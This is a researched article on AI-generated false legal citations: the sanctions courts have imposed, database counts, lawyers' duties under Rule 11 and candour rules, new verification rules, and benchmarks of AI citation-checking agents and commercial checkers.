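About nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. One passage attributed a long and very helpful quotation to *National Steel Products*, a real California decision that does not contain it. Wilner found the problem himself by looking up the cases. He emailed the lawyers about two citations he could not confirm, and they sent a revised brief the same day. It left out those two but still contained about half a dozen other errors, and the lawyers did not mention AI in their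 covering email.

Wilner threw out the briefs, refused the plaintiff's request for the documents and ordered the firms to pay $31,100, mostly to cover his own fees for dealing with the problem. He wrote that the cited authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him, and that he had nearly put them in an order. He observed that the false citations were not far wrong about the underlying law, but did not accept this as a defence.

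### Real precedents with the opposite result

Checking that a case exists would not have helped in two incidents from 2026. Demir reports that in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a federal court in New York reviewed filings in October whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) describes a similar failure in more detail.

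After John Farris pleaded guilty in a Kentucky drug case, the trial judge increased his sentencing level because he had led others. Farris appealed. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. The file name of the brief submitted to the court was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

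The brief stated that the Sixth Circuit had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. The brief also cited *United States v. Anthony*, in which the court did cancel an increase, but because of how the trial judge had counted the people involved. The brief claimed there was no evidence that Anthony had directed anyone, although Anthony had conceded that he had. Three quotations were not in the cited sources, and the judges could not find similar wording elsewhere.

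*Washington* and *Anthony* are both binding in the Sixth Circuit, so a tool that ranks cases by authority would have been right to put them near the top. But the draft misstated what the two cases had decided, and the judges found the error because they read their own precedents. They removed the lawyer from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

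### A correction that removed the quotation marks

In January 2026 the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and propositions. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool he was testing, to help draft and shorten the arguments. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and did not verify the authorities himself.

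The next day he filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. He was no longer claiming that the courts had used those words, but he was still misstating what they had decided.

The court fined the lawyer $2,500. It spared the firm because the firm had a written policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer's clients won the fee dispute anyway, so an argument can be right even if a citation supporting it is false.

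Government lawyers have also filed briefs with these errors. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court in North Carolina found that a former federal prosecutor had knowingly submitted an AI-drafted brief with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. The court limited the sanction to a public reprimand because he had already suffered professional consequences.

### When the error is in the court's order

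In Georgia, invented law ended up in a judicial order, as Wilner had feared. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the state's Court of Appeals reviewed a trial judge's refusal to reopen a divorce. The judge had signed an order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two nonexistent cases. The wife pointed this out on appeal, and the lawyer's brief defending the order then cited eleven more bogus cases. The appeals court suspected generative AI but named no tool. It cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

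Judges' offices have also produced such errors. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a ruling in a shareholder lawsuit against the company CorMedix. A defence lawyer had written to him that the ruling misstated the outcomes of three cases and contained false quotations. Neals later said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his office's policy. Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, withdrew an order the same month and later said a law clerk had used Perplexity in drafting it.

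Citation errors in a court's ruling can do more damage than those in a brief. Other lawyers may cite the ruling as authority, and a search engine that ranks by court will rank it like any other ruling from that court. The opposing side also has an interest in attacking a brief, while a party that has won has little reason to look for faults in the ruling.

### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known database of citation errors in court filings. It listed 2,203 matters worldwide on 19 October 2026, of which 1,264 dated from 2026, according to Demir. In 933 of them overall, a party had cited a real authority for a point that the authority does not support. The database had listed 1,455 matters in mid-May, so it grew by about half in five months.

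Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the entries on 12 October. The United States had 1,492, including 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and there were 361 in the first nine and a half months of 2026.

Only 117 of the 587 entries name the tool used. About 57 of these name ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. Some name several tools. For a 2025 Colorado case that ended in $6,000 of sanctions, Charlotin lists seven, including ChatGPT, Claude and Westlaw's AI. Because ChatGPT has far more users than any legal product, these counts don't show which tool is more accurate.

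None of the totals is an error rate. The database includes a matter only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on false AI material. Roughly, the number of entries depends on four things:

Entries = AI-assisted filings × share with a false citation × share of those that a court notices and discusses × share of those that the database finds

If twice as many lawyers used AI and nothing else changed, the number of entries would double without any individual lawyer becoming more careless. The number would also rise if judges became more suspicious. It is impossible to tell from the total which factor has grown, and nobody knows how many filings contain false citations that no court has noticed. The 933 figure is probably the most incomplete, because a reader can detect an invented case by searching for its name but has to read a real one to find that it doesn't support the point.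 The outcomes range from a warning in a footnote to the loss of a case, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how often ChatGPT models produce false legal citations. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of the models and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name and number did not match. About 25 percent of the early models' citations were false. The rate was 1.23 percent for the best version, from mid-2024, but 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

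Even a low rate matters in a document with many citations. If errors fell at random, the chance of at least one false citation among 20 would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0123)^20 ≈ 22 percent for the best version

1 − (1 − 0.0657)^20 ≈ 74 percent for GPT-5.1

In practice, errors probably cluster in some documents, so the share of affected documents would be lower. Newer models also wrote more citations per document and chose less famous cases, which take longer to check. The figures don't count citations to real cases with invented holdings, and models newer than GPT-5.1 may do better or worse.

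### What a signature certifies

American courts could already punish these filings under existing law. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs papers filed in federal civil cases at trial level. By presenting a paper to the court, a lawyer certifies that its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law" or by a reasonable argument for changing the law. This certification covers what the lawyer knows or believes "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so a lawyer who fails to check can break the rule without lying.

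Under the rule, a sanction may go no further than needed to deter the same conduct by this lawyer or others. A firm shares responsibility with its lawyers unless the circumstances are exceptional. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the other side 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, but a judge acting on their own initiative only has to ask for an explanation first. Appeals courts rely instead on their own rules and on an inherent power to punish abuse of the court process.

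*Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California Court of Appeal decision, states the strictest version of the duty. A lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve the writing in an appeal brief, and 21 of the brief's 23 case quotations were fabricated. The court fined the lawyer $10,000 and held that no filing should contain a citation, whatever its source, that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified. A paralegal's check or a working link in a research tool is not enough to meet that standard.

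The court in *Noland* also refused to award the opponents their legal fees, partly because they had not noticed or reported the fabricated citations. A lawyer who receives a brief therefore has good reason to check its citations too.

Lawyers also have a separate duty of candour, which means being honest with the court. Most states base their ethics rules on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Model Rule 3.3 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of law and requires the lawyer to correct an important one made earlier. A careless citation may not break this rule when filed, but once the opponent or the judge points out the error, the lawyer knows about it and has to correct it.

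Many lawyers get into worse trouble when they explain their errors to the court. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) lists 16 fabricated quotations and five other misstatements in a brief to the Fifth Circuit. One of the misstatements was that the court had reversed a sanction in an earlier case, when it had affirmed the sanction. The lawyer first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. The judges searched the free databases she named, could not find the quotations, and fined her $2,500. They wrote that a more candid answer would probably have led to a lighter sanction.

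In June 2026, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practice before it for six months and fined each $2,500. According to Vaquill, the court thought an early admission might have reduced the penalty. It told lawyers who discover a citation error to alert the court and the opponent immediately and disclose where the error came from.

### Binding cases that a brief leaves out

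Model Rule 3.3 also covers silence. A lawyer must tell the court about a decision if four conditions hold:

- it comes from the controlling jurisdiction;
- it is directly adverse to the client's position;
- the lawyer knows about it;
- the opponent has not already cited it.

Suppose an employer's lawyer in Cleveland wants to rely on the sole-cause rule for the ADA. If the lawyer knows that *Lewis* rejected the rule in 2012 and the employee's side hasn't cited *Lewis*, the lawyer has to cite the decision and can then try to distinguish it. The lawyer doesn't have to volunteer a Ninth Circuit decision that says the same thing. Whether a decision is binding therefore affects what a lawyer has to disclose as well as what a judge has to follow.

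The duty applies only to what the lawyer actually knows, although a disciplinary body can infer knowledge from the circumstances. A lawyer whose research tool never showed *Lewis* has not broken this part of the rule, but may still have failed to make the reasonable inquiry that Rule 11 requires or to provide competent representation. The client could also sue for negligence. If the tool listed *Lewis* among its sources and the lawyer never opened it, the search history could be used as evidence against the lawyer.

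Courts punished such omissions long before AI. In *Jorgenson v. County of Volusia* (1988), the Eleventh Circuit upheld Rule 11 sanctions against lawyers who had asked for an emergency order without citing controlling decisions against them. In 2026 a New York appeals court considered an AI-assisted brief that invented binding law, with fictitious quotations from the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. According to Minnesota Lawyer (2026), the judges found the quotations "wholly contrary to actual law" and ordered the lawyer to pay $8,000 and his firm $2,500.

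Court orders about AI mostly concern invented cases, false quotations and misstated holdings. Overruled cases seem to be much less prominent in them, but AI tools may still rely on such cases often. If a brief cites *Monette* for the sole-cause rule, an opponent who runs a citator will cite *Lewis* in response and win the point. The judge has little reason to investigate further, because nothing in the brief is invented, so the mistake never appears in a database of sanctions.

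### Do sanctions deter?

Wilner argued that if false citations cause a client to lose a motion, other lawyers will notice and avoid the shortcut. He accepted that the lawyers in *Lacey* would not do it again, but the rule also required him to consider whether others would.

Elrod was more pessimistic, writing in February 2026 that the problem was getting worse despite news stories, training courses and judges' warnings. Eight months earlier, for example, a trial judge in Texas had found that the lawyer in the Fifth Circuit's case had acted recklessly in another matter, but did not fine her, trusting that she had learned to be more careful.

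Some lawyers have kept filing false citations after a warning in the same case. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reports that Steven Feldman filed documents with false citations three times in a New York trademark dispute. Because of Feldman's conduct, the judge entered judgment against his client. In October the judge ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In another New York case, a lawyer argued that 90 percent of his citations were accurate. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* notes that he filed many of the fake ones after he knew about the problem. He had to pay $5,000 for them.

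Liu, Stammbach and Henderson conclude that sanctions are "reactive and unevenly applied" and do not address the underlying causes. The amounts support the claim that sanctions are uneven. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) reports that a court in Chicago made a lawyer and a large firm pay $59,500 over a brief with 14 misrepresented points of law. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit imposed a fine of $2,500 over 21 errors. The amounts differ partly because the Chicago payment reimbursed the opponent's legal fees, which depend on how much work the errors caused.

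The growing number of cases doesn't prove that sanctions have failed, because the use of AI has also grown quickly and there might have been many more false citations without sanctions. A test of whether sanctions work would compare the share of AI-assisted filings with false citations before and after a well-publicized sanction, or between courts that punish false citations heavily and courts that don't. Nobody appears to have done this.

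Simple arithmetic suggests that a typical fine is a weak deterrent by itself. Vaquill puts the median payment in the American lawyers' cases at $3,000, among the 158 entries that record one. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs ten minutes to check each of 25 citations. The check takes a little over four hours and costs $1,250. A lawyer who cared only about money would do it only if skipping it carried more than a 42 percent chance of a $3,000 fine, and the true chance is probably much lower. Suspension, bad publicity, lost clients and professional pride matter far more to most lawyers. Making the check faster would also make the same fine a stronger deterrent.

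### Does AI need rules of its own?

In 2024 the Fifth Circuit considered, but did not adopt, a rule requiring everyone filing a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output for accuracy. Thirteen judges, professors and practitioners sent comments, and many argued that the rules already required accuracy. The court instead posted a reminder on its website. In *Fletcher*, Elrod wrote that the existing rules were "well equipped" for these cases.

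Rules that require lawyers to disclose AI use are also hard to follow, because research databases and word processors now have AI built in and few lawyers can be certain that they used none. A disclosure doesn't show whether the citations are right, and a lawyer who skips the check may be just as careless in signing a certificate that it was done. Individual judges have still introduced such requirements. The law firm Ropes & Gray lists a New York court whose rule, effective October 2025, required parties who use generative AI to certify that they had verified their filings. The court warned that it would strike filings without a certificate.

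Newer rules and proposals concentrate on the citations instead of the tool:

| Place | What it would require | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Filings must verify that the authorities exist and are accurately cited | The state's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 |
| California | Lawyers must verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate | State Bar proposal; comments closed on 6 August 2026, not adopted by October |
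| Texas | Signers represent that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | The state's Supreme Court gave preliminary approval on 26 June 2026 |

The Florida entry comes from UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) and the other two from Demir. Since September 2025, a separate California rule has required the state's courts to adopt policies on their own use of generative AI. It addresses errors like those in the New Jersey and Mississippi orders, which a rule for lawyers cannot cover.

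The proposals would add more to existing duties in some places than in others. In federal court, Rule 11 already requires a reasonable inquiry, so a duty to verify would mostly spell out what that means. California's candour rule is mainly about what a lawyer knows, so the amendment would add more by making it a breach not to check. The Texas change could matter even more. Its current Rule 13 penalizes a groundless filing only if the signer also acted in bad faith or to harass someone, which is hard to prove against a lawyer who trusted a chatbot. A direct statement that nothing is fabricated would be simpler for judges to enforce.

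All three texts focus on whether authorities exist and whether the filing reports them correctly. None clearly requires the signer to check that a case is still good law or binds the court. The *Monette* brief could arguably satisfy all three. Rule 11's older, vaguer phrase "warranted by existing law" covers that brief better than the rules written with AI in mind.

### People without a lawyer or a database

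People who represent themselves account for 59 percent of the American entries in Charlotin's database. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, links this to the fact that most Americans can't afford a lawyer and turn to free or cheap AI tools. But self-represented people also bring half of the cases in the federal courts of appeals, according to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*. The database therefore doesn't show that they make more mistakes per filing than lawyers do.

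The problem extends beyond the United States. *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, in Barrister Magazine, counts at least 38 decisions in the United Kingdom that involved false material, 21 of them with self-represented litigants and 10 with lawyers. One of the earliest rulings came from Western Australia, six weeks before the *Mata* sanctions. In *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (2023), a man without a lawyer wanted his criminal case moved to another state. The Court of Appeal found that the authorities he cited for the power to move it were fictitious, and suspected that a program such as ChatGPT had helped with his submissions. It dismissed the appeal, which had no merit on other grounds either, and imposed no penalty.

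Rule 11 applies to anyone who signs a filing, including people without a lawyer. What counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances, so a judge can expect less from someone with no legal training. Some courts have still been strict. In June 2023, according to Charlotin, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented person's complaint that contained two invented cases and ordered payment of the other side's legal fees.

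Leniency costs the opponent money, because they have to pay a lawyer to search for cases that don't exist. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out that when the person filing doesn't check the citations, opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to do it. They recommend automated checking, better public access to legal data, and guidance on AI for people without lawyers.

CourtListener, Google Scholar and Justia let anyone look up a citation and read many opinions for free, which is enough to expose an invented case and often a false quotation. Schwartz knew in 2023 that such sites existed. Finding out whether a case is still good law is much harder without a commercial citator. Someone who can't use one, even at a public law library, has to search for later opinions that cite the case and read them one by one. For a case with hundreds of citations, that could take days.

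## AI systems that check citations

Opening every case cited in a long brief takes hours, and someone without a commercial database may not be able to open them all. Software can do part of this work. The simplest checkers look up each citation to see whether the case exists. Newer ones also have a language model read the opinion and judge whether it supports the claim it is cited for.

Free chatbots have not reduced the work of checking citations. Liu and colleagues at Princeton found that the share of ChatGPT's citations that were false rose again after mid-2024. To make their requests realistic, they collected court filings with AI-generated false citations and worked out what requests could have produced them. Each model they tested had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, which many people without lawyers use. The rise is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but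 the finding may not apply to other companies' models or paid versions.

One version of GPT-4o cited much less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 later citations, so many lawyers would have recognized them. The median for the GPT-4o version was 105.

### Looking up a citation

Free Law Project (2024) launched a free lookup to catch invented cases. A person or a program sends it up to 64,000 characters of text, or about fifty pages. Software picks out the citations and compares them with the CourtListener database. CourtListener had nearly ten million citations at the launch and now has 18.1 million, according to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*. Each citation gets one of five results:

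- **Found:** the volume, reporter and page lead to a case.
- **Not found:** the citation has a valid form but matches nothing in the database.
- **Unknown reporter:** the text looks like a citation, but no such reporter exists, as in "33 Umbrella 422".
- **Several matches:** "1 H. 150", for example, fits both an old Ohio reporter and the Hawaii Reports.
- **Not checked:** the request contained more than 250 citations.

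A "found" result means only that the citation's numbers are real. The lookup doesn't compare names, so "Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338" gets the same result as *Cinel v. Connick*, the case actually printed there. The user has to read the name in the returned record. A "not found" result doesn't prove that a citation was fabricated. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from appeal briefs written before ChatGPT existed, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854, about one in ten.

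### An agent that reads the opinion

To check more than existence, Liu and colleagues built an agent, a language model that chooses an action, sees the result and then chooses the next one. It works on a short excerpt from a brief, roughly in this order:

1. It lists every citation, quotation and statement of a holding in the excerpt and marks each one as pending.
2. It looks up the citation in CourtListener. If that fails, it searches by case name and then on the open web.
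3. It compares the names. If the case doesn't exist or has a different name, it marks the citation as false and skips the remaining checks.
4. It opens the opinion and searches for a short, distinctive part of each quotation.
5. It compares the pincite with the page markers in the text, if there are any.
6. It reads the relevant passages to see whether the court held what the brief claims.

The agent updates its list after each action and at the end returns everything it has marked as false. It is instructed to choose the action that should reduce its uncertainty most. This idea comes from a statistical method for designing experiments, but here the model judges the reduction in words rather than calculating it. The agent can take up to 30 actions per excerpt.

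One excerpt quoted two phrases from *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, at pages 608 to 609. The agent first looked up page 608 as if a case began there and found nothing. It then tried page 599, found the case and confirmed both phrases in the opinion. CourtListener's copy had no page numbers, so the agent searched the web for another copy. By step 28 it still had no firm proof of the page numbers, and it left the citation unflagged.

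### Five kinds of error

The team tested the agent on a dataset of 1,300 excerpts called LePhantomCite. A thousand come from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and the researchers put errors into half of these. The other 300 are short statements of a case's holding that language models wrote for Dahl and colleagues' earlier study. The researchers checked these on Westlaw and found only 42 correct. In total, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations contain an error. These are the five types:

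| Error | Number | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 158 | Invented a reporter, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" |
| Wrong name | 189 | Joined the name of one real case to the number of another |
| Wrong pincite | 177 | Moved the page to an earlier one in the same case |
| Misquotation | 167 | Replaced one or two words with synonyms |
| Misstated holding | 416 | Changed the rule, or used a model's wrong summary |

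The nonexistent cases are easier to catch than many of the fabricated cases found in practice. Any program with a list of reporters can reject "Cal. Rptr. 4th", which does not exist, whereas the citation for the fictional *Varghese* gave a real volume of a real reporter. The misquotations are harder to catch than most found in practice, because those often resemble nothing in the opinion.

The researchers ran the agent on 390 of the excerpts with five models. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using Opus 4.8 and with access to CourtListener. The last column shows how each model did from memory, without tools.

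| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | 65.0% | 40.0% | 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21.1% | 55.1% | 30.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 41.1% | 18.6% | 20.7% |

GPT-5 found the most errors, but Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms. Tools increased every model's recall, but they lowered the F1 scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B because those models also flagged many more sound passages. Gemini tended to treat a citation's absence from CourtListener as evidence of fabrication. Of the 132 real citations in the test that the lookup couldn't find, Gemini flagged 66 percent, GPT-5 25 percent and Claude Code 11 percent.

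Recall also depended heavily on the type of error:

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Wrong name | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Misquotation | 95% | 72% | 79% |
| Misstated holding | 83% | 66% | 60% |
| Wrong pincite | 53% | 4% | 19% |

Claude Code ran with a shorter prompt than the other agents, which may partly explain why it almost never caught a wrong page.

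The published percentages imply that the test contained 314 errors and that GPT-5 missed 49 of them. In 18 of the 49, it reached the limit of 30 actions before checking the citation. In another 15, it stopped early, left out part of a citation or returned its answer in the wrong format. A higher limit and more reliable software might fix many of these. Cost would still be a problem, since GPT-5 averaged 15 actions on excerpts with only three or four citations. At that rate, a brief with 50 citations would take more than 200.

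### Fifty citations, two of them wrong

A recall of 84.4 percent sounds useful, but a lawyer also has to deal with the false alarms. The abstract gives only recall (R) and F1 for GPT-5, and precision (P) follows from those two:

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

About six in ten of the system's flags were wrong in a test where one in four citations contained an error. Most briefs have far fewer errors, and the share of wrong flags rises when errors are rare, because there are fewer real errors to find and more sound citations to flag by mistake.

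The results allow a rough estimate of how much it falls. GPT-5 found 265 errors and raised about 385 false alarms. The test excerpts contained roughly 1,020 sound citations, so it raised about 38 false alarms per 100 of them. For a brief with 50 citations, two of them wrong:

Errors found: 2 × 0.844 ≈ 1.7

False alarms: 48 × 0.38 ≈ 18

Precision: 1.7 / (1.7 + 18) ≈ 9 percent

GPT-5 would give the lawyer about 20 flags, of which one or two would be right. By the same calculation, Claude Code would raise about three false alarms but find only 1.3 of the two errors on average. At ten minutes per citation, checking GPT-5's flags would take a little over three hours, compared with more than eight for the whole brief. A lawyer with a duty to read every cited case can't skip the 30 unflagged ones, so the flags are mainly useful for deciding which cases to read first.

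The true number of false alarms may be lower, partly because the paper scores passages of text and not whole citations. One sound citation can produce several false alarms if the agent separately flags its page, its quotation and its holding. If the error is in the sentence before a citation and the agent flags the citation instead, the paper counts both a false alarm and a miss.

The original lawyers also made mistakes. The researchers rechecked GPT-5's apparent false alarms about invented cases, wrong names and misquotations, and the paper lists 17 real errors, such as "216 F.3d" for "276 F.3d". They corrected the answer key for these, but they don't report a similar check of GPT-5's flags about pages and holdings, where lawyers are at least as likely to have been careless. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

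### Checking claims against a full opinion

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested only the reading step. Their dataset, PARCEL, uses 85 decisions that New York's highest court issued in 2024 and 2025. A language model wrote 3,396 claims about the decisions, imitating the short summaries that lawyers put in parentheses after a citation. The decisions support 849 of the claims, contradict 1,698, and neither support nor contradict the other 849. Each model tested received one claim and the full decision, and had to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not found".

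The last two columns show how often a model wrongly answered "supported":

| Model | Accuracy | Contradicted claims passed | Claims without support passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM 4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
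| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

The models wrongly accepted between 3.5 and 19.2 percent of the claims that were contradicted or unsupported. Every model accepted more unsupported claims than contradicted ones. One reason is that a contradiction appears in a particular place in the opinion. If a brief says the court reversed and the opinion ends with "affirmed", that word is enough to show the claim is wrong. To be sure that support is missing, a model has to check the whole opinion.

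Models also rely on information from their training that isn't in the cited decision. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the number of the traffic law that makes this a crime, but most of the models answered "supported". Demir and Canbaz count that as an error because the words aren't in the decision. A practising lawyer would probably accept the description, so the strict grading slightly overstates the problem. But relying on outside information is dangerous when a claim states the law correctly and the cited court never said it.

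The gap was smallest for the best model, and Llama accounts for much of the average. Without Llama, the models passed about 10 percent of the unsupported claims and 4 percent of the contradicted ones. Gemini 3 Flash's score should be read with some caution because the model was used to help build the dataset. All seven models misjudged the same claim in only 8 of 3,396 cases, so a second model could catch many of the first one's mistakes, though there would be more flags to review.

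The unsupported claims that were hardest to detect involved what the paper calls phantom citations, where a claim says that a decision discussed a real precedent it never mentions. Llama recognized only 24 percent of these. Searching the decision for the precedent's name would expose most of them.

### Why the scores differ so much

Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 27 percent in the Princeton agent and an accuracy of 90 percent on PARCEL. GPT-OSS 120B scored 30.5 and 90 percent, respectively. Both models' average F1 across PARCEL's three labels was also 90 percent, so the gap must come from the tests rather than the models or the choice of measure.

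In PARCEL, the model was given the right opinion and one claim to judge. The Princeton agent had to find and open each case, identify which words in the brief depended on it, and return the exact passage that was wrong. An error at any stage counted against it.

PARCEL's sentences also differ from those in real briefs. A model wrote the accurate claims directly from the decision, so they match it closely, and the seven models together wrongly rejected only 2 percent of them. Lawyers compress, generalize and stretch what a decision says. Whether the decision supports such a sentence is often a matter of judgment, which makes false alarms more likely.

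Verma's experiment gave models real sentences from court opinions and briefs, along with the text of the cited page. When the citation pointed to a case from an unrelated document, fourteen model configurations caught between 93 and 100 percent of the errors. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 percent in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's rate in court opinions from 48.5 to 59.8 percent. Some of the wrong pages may have supported the sentence by chance, since legal analysts agreed with the labels only 84 to 88 percent of the time, but the models clearly missed some pages that were wrong.

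The models also differed in how readily they rejected citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 4 percent of the sound citations in court opinions but caught 37 percent of the citations to the wrong page. GPT-4o caught 61 percent of the wrong-page citations but rejected 35 percent of the sound ones.

Ordinary text search could have caught many of the errors. When a sentence contained a quotation and GPT-5 accepted the wrong page, the quoted words were missing from that page 92 percent of the time. A sensible checker would therefore use text search for names and quotations, and use a language model only for questions of meaning.

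### The questions these tests leave out

The Princeton benchmark covers the first two of the four questions a lawyer has to answer about a case, whether it exists and whether it says what it is cited for. PARCEL covers only the second. Verma also tested the second and notes that the study leaves out, among other things, whether a case is binding or has been overruled.

The Princeton answer key marks every unaltered citation as correct unless the researchers found an error in it. An agent that warned about an overruled case would therefore have lost points for a false alarm. A citation to *Monette* at page 1178 for the sole-cause rule would pass all three tests.

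The claims in PARCEL that come closest to testing authority credit the majority's ruling to a dissent, or the reverse. The models caught 86 percent of these on average, their lowest rate for any kind of contradicted claim, and two models caught only 77 percent. Verma reports a similar mistake: GPT-5 accepted a page from a dissent in *United States v. Seckinger* as support for a rule that the dissent does not state. A checker that can't tell a dissent from a majority opinion will pass some citations that have no binding force.

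### Checkers on sale

Black's *Fighting Hallucinations* lists seven citation checkers for American lawyers. Clearbrief, Benchly and BriefCatch include theirs in software for writing briefs, while CaseRead, LawDroid's CiteCheck AI, CiteSentinel and GroundTruth can be used as separate tools. Prices start at zero, and CiteSentinel's start at $19.99 per document. Some checkers only confirm that cases exist. BriefCatch does this with a database, then uses AI to look for misquotations and misstated holdings. Black advises lawyers to ask about accuracy but gives no figures for any of the seven.

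A citation checker's database matters as much as its model. Ambrogi (2025) reports in *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* that Clearbrief uses cases from Fastcase and vLex, and also from LexisNexis for customers who subscribe to it. Clearbrief's report is meant to give a law firm partner proof that somebody checked the citations.

CiteCheck AI relies on CourtListener, and in a journalist's trial it wrongly rejected real cases. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes the trial, which used a brief that mixed real cases with invented ones. The tool caught the invented cases, but it also marked real cases as invalid if they had only a Westlaw number, with the same message it gave for the invented ones. It rejected other real cases because the brief had abbreviated their names. This was one person's trial with one brief, but it is among the few tests of these products by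 anyone other than the seller.

Filevine ran a much larger test of its own checker, Legal Tech Monitor reports. The company started from 1,314 matters in which a judge had identified suspected AI errors, kept only the federal filings by lawyers, and had complete records for 68 of them. The briefs contained 2,073 citations. The checker verified 62 percent and flagged 38 percent, including 8 percent with severe problems such as a nonexistent case or a misstated holding. On average, each brief had about 30 citations, and the checker flagged about 12 of them, two or three for severe problems.

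One brief claimed that an appeals court had ruled against employers who require workers to be "100% healed" before they return. The phrase appears in the opinion, but only in the worker's request to go back to full duty. A keyword search would have found the phrase but missed the error, so the model was needed to check the context.

Filevine says the checker caught the same defects the courts had identified. It gives no rate of false alarms, and it couldn't have measured one properly without briefs known to be free of defects. Some flags meant only that the system could not access the source. An outside test could use the Princeton dataset, which Liu and colleagues recommend that public agencies use to audit checkers before buying one.

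Black omits the research companies' own checkers, which can draw on the fullest collections of cases and on a citator. In *If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It* (2026), Emily Colbert of Thomson Reuters argues that lawyers must be able to trace an AI tool's output to its source and see whether that source is still good law. This is a vendor's argument rather than a measurement. The standard it proposes is higher than the one the benchmarks apply, and it favors companies that own a citator.

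### What a checker can't open

Court opinions belong to the public, but no single free service has every US opinion. The federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search. Many minor decisions have only a Westlaw or Lexis number, and searching for that number in a free database may fail even if the database has the opinion under another reference.

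A good agent can sometimes check a citation even when the case is missing from a database. When GPT-5 couldn't find *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, in CourtListener, it searched the web and found another federal court document that cited the case under the same number. Claude Code instead looked for the text of the missing opinions. Searching for the text avoids many false alarms but leaves the Westlaw number unchecked.

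Some opinions also lack page numbers, because the numbers come from the commercial publishers' printed volumes. About a fifth of the opinions the agents opened had no usable text or no page numbers.

Liu and colleagues call access to case law a binding constraint on checking citations. Their results support this better for missed errors than for false alarms. Of the 49 errors GPT-5 missed, 25 were wrong pincites. Only 33 of its roughly 385 false alarms came from real cases that CourtListener lacked, so a complete free database would remove less than a tenth of them.

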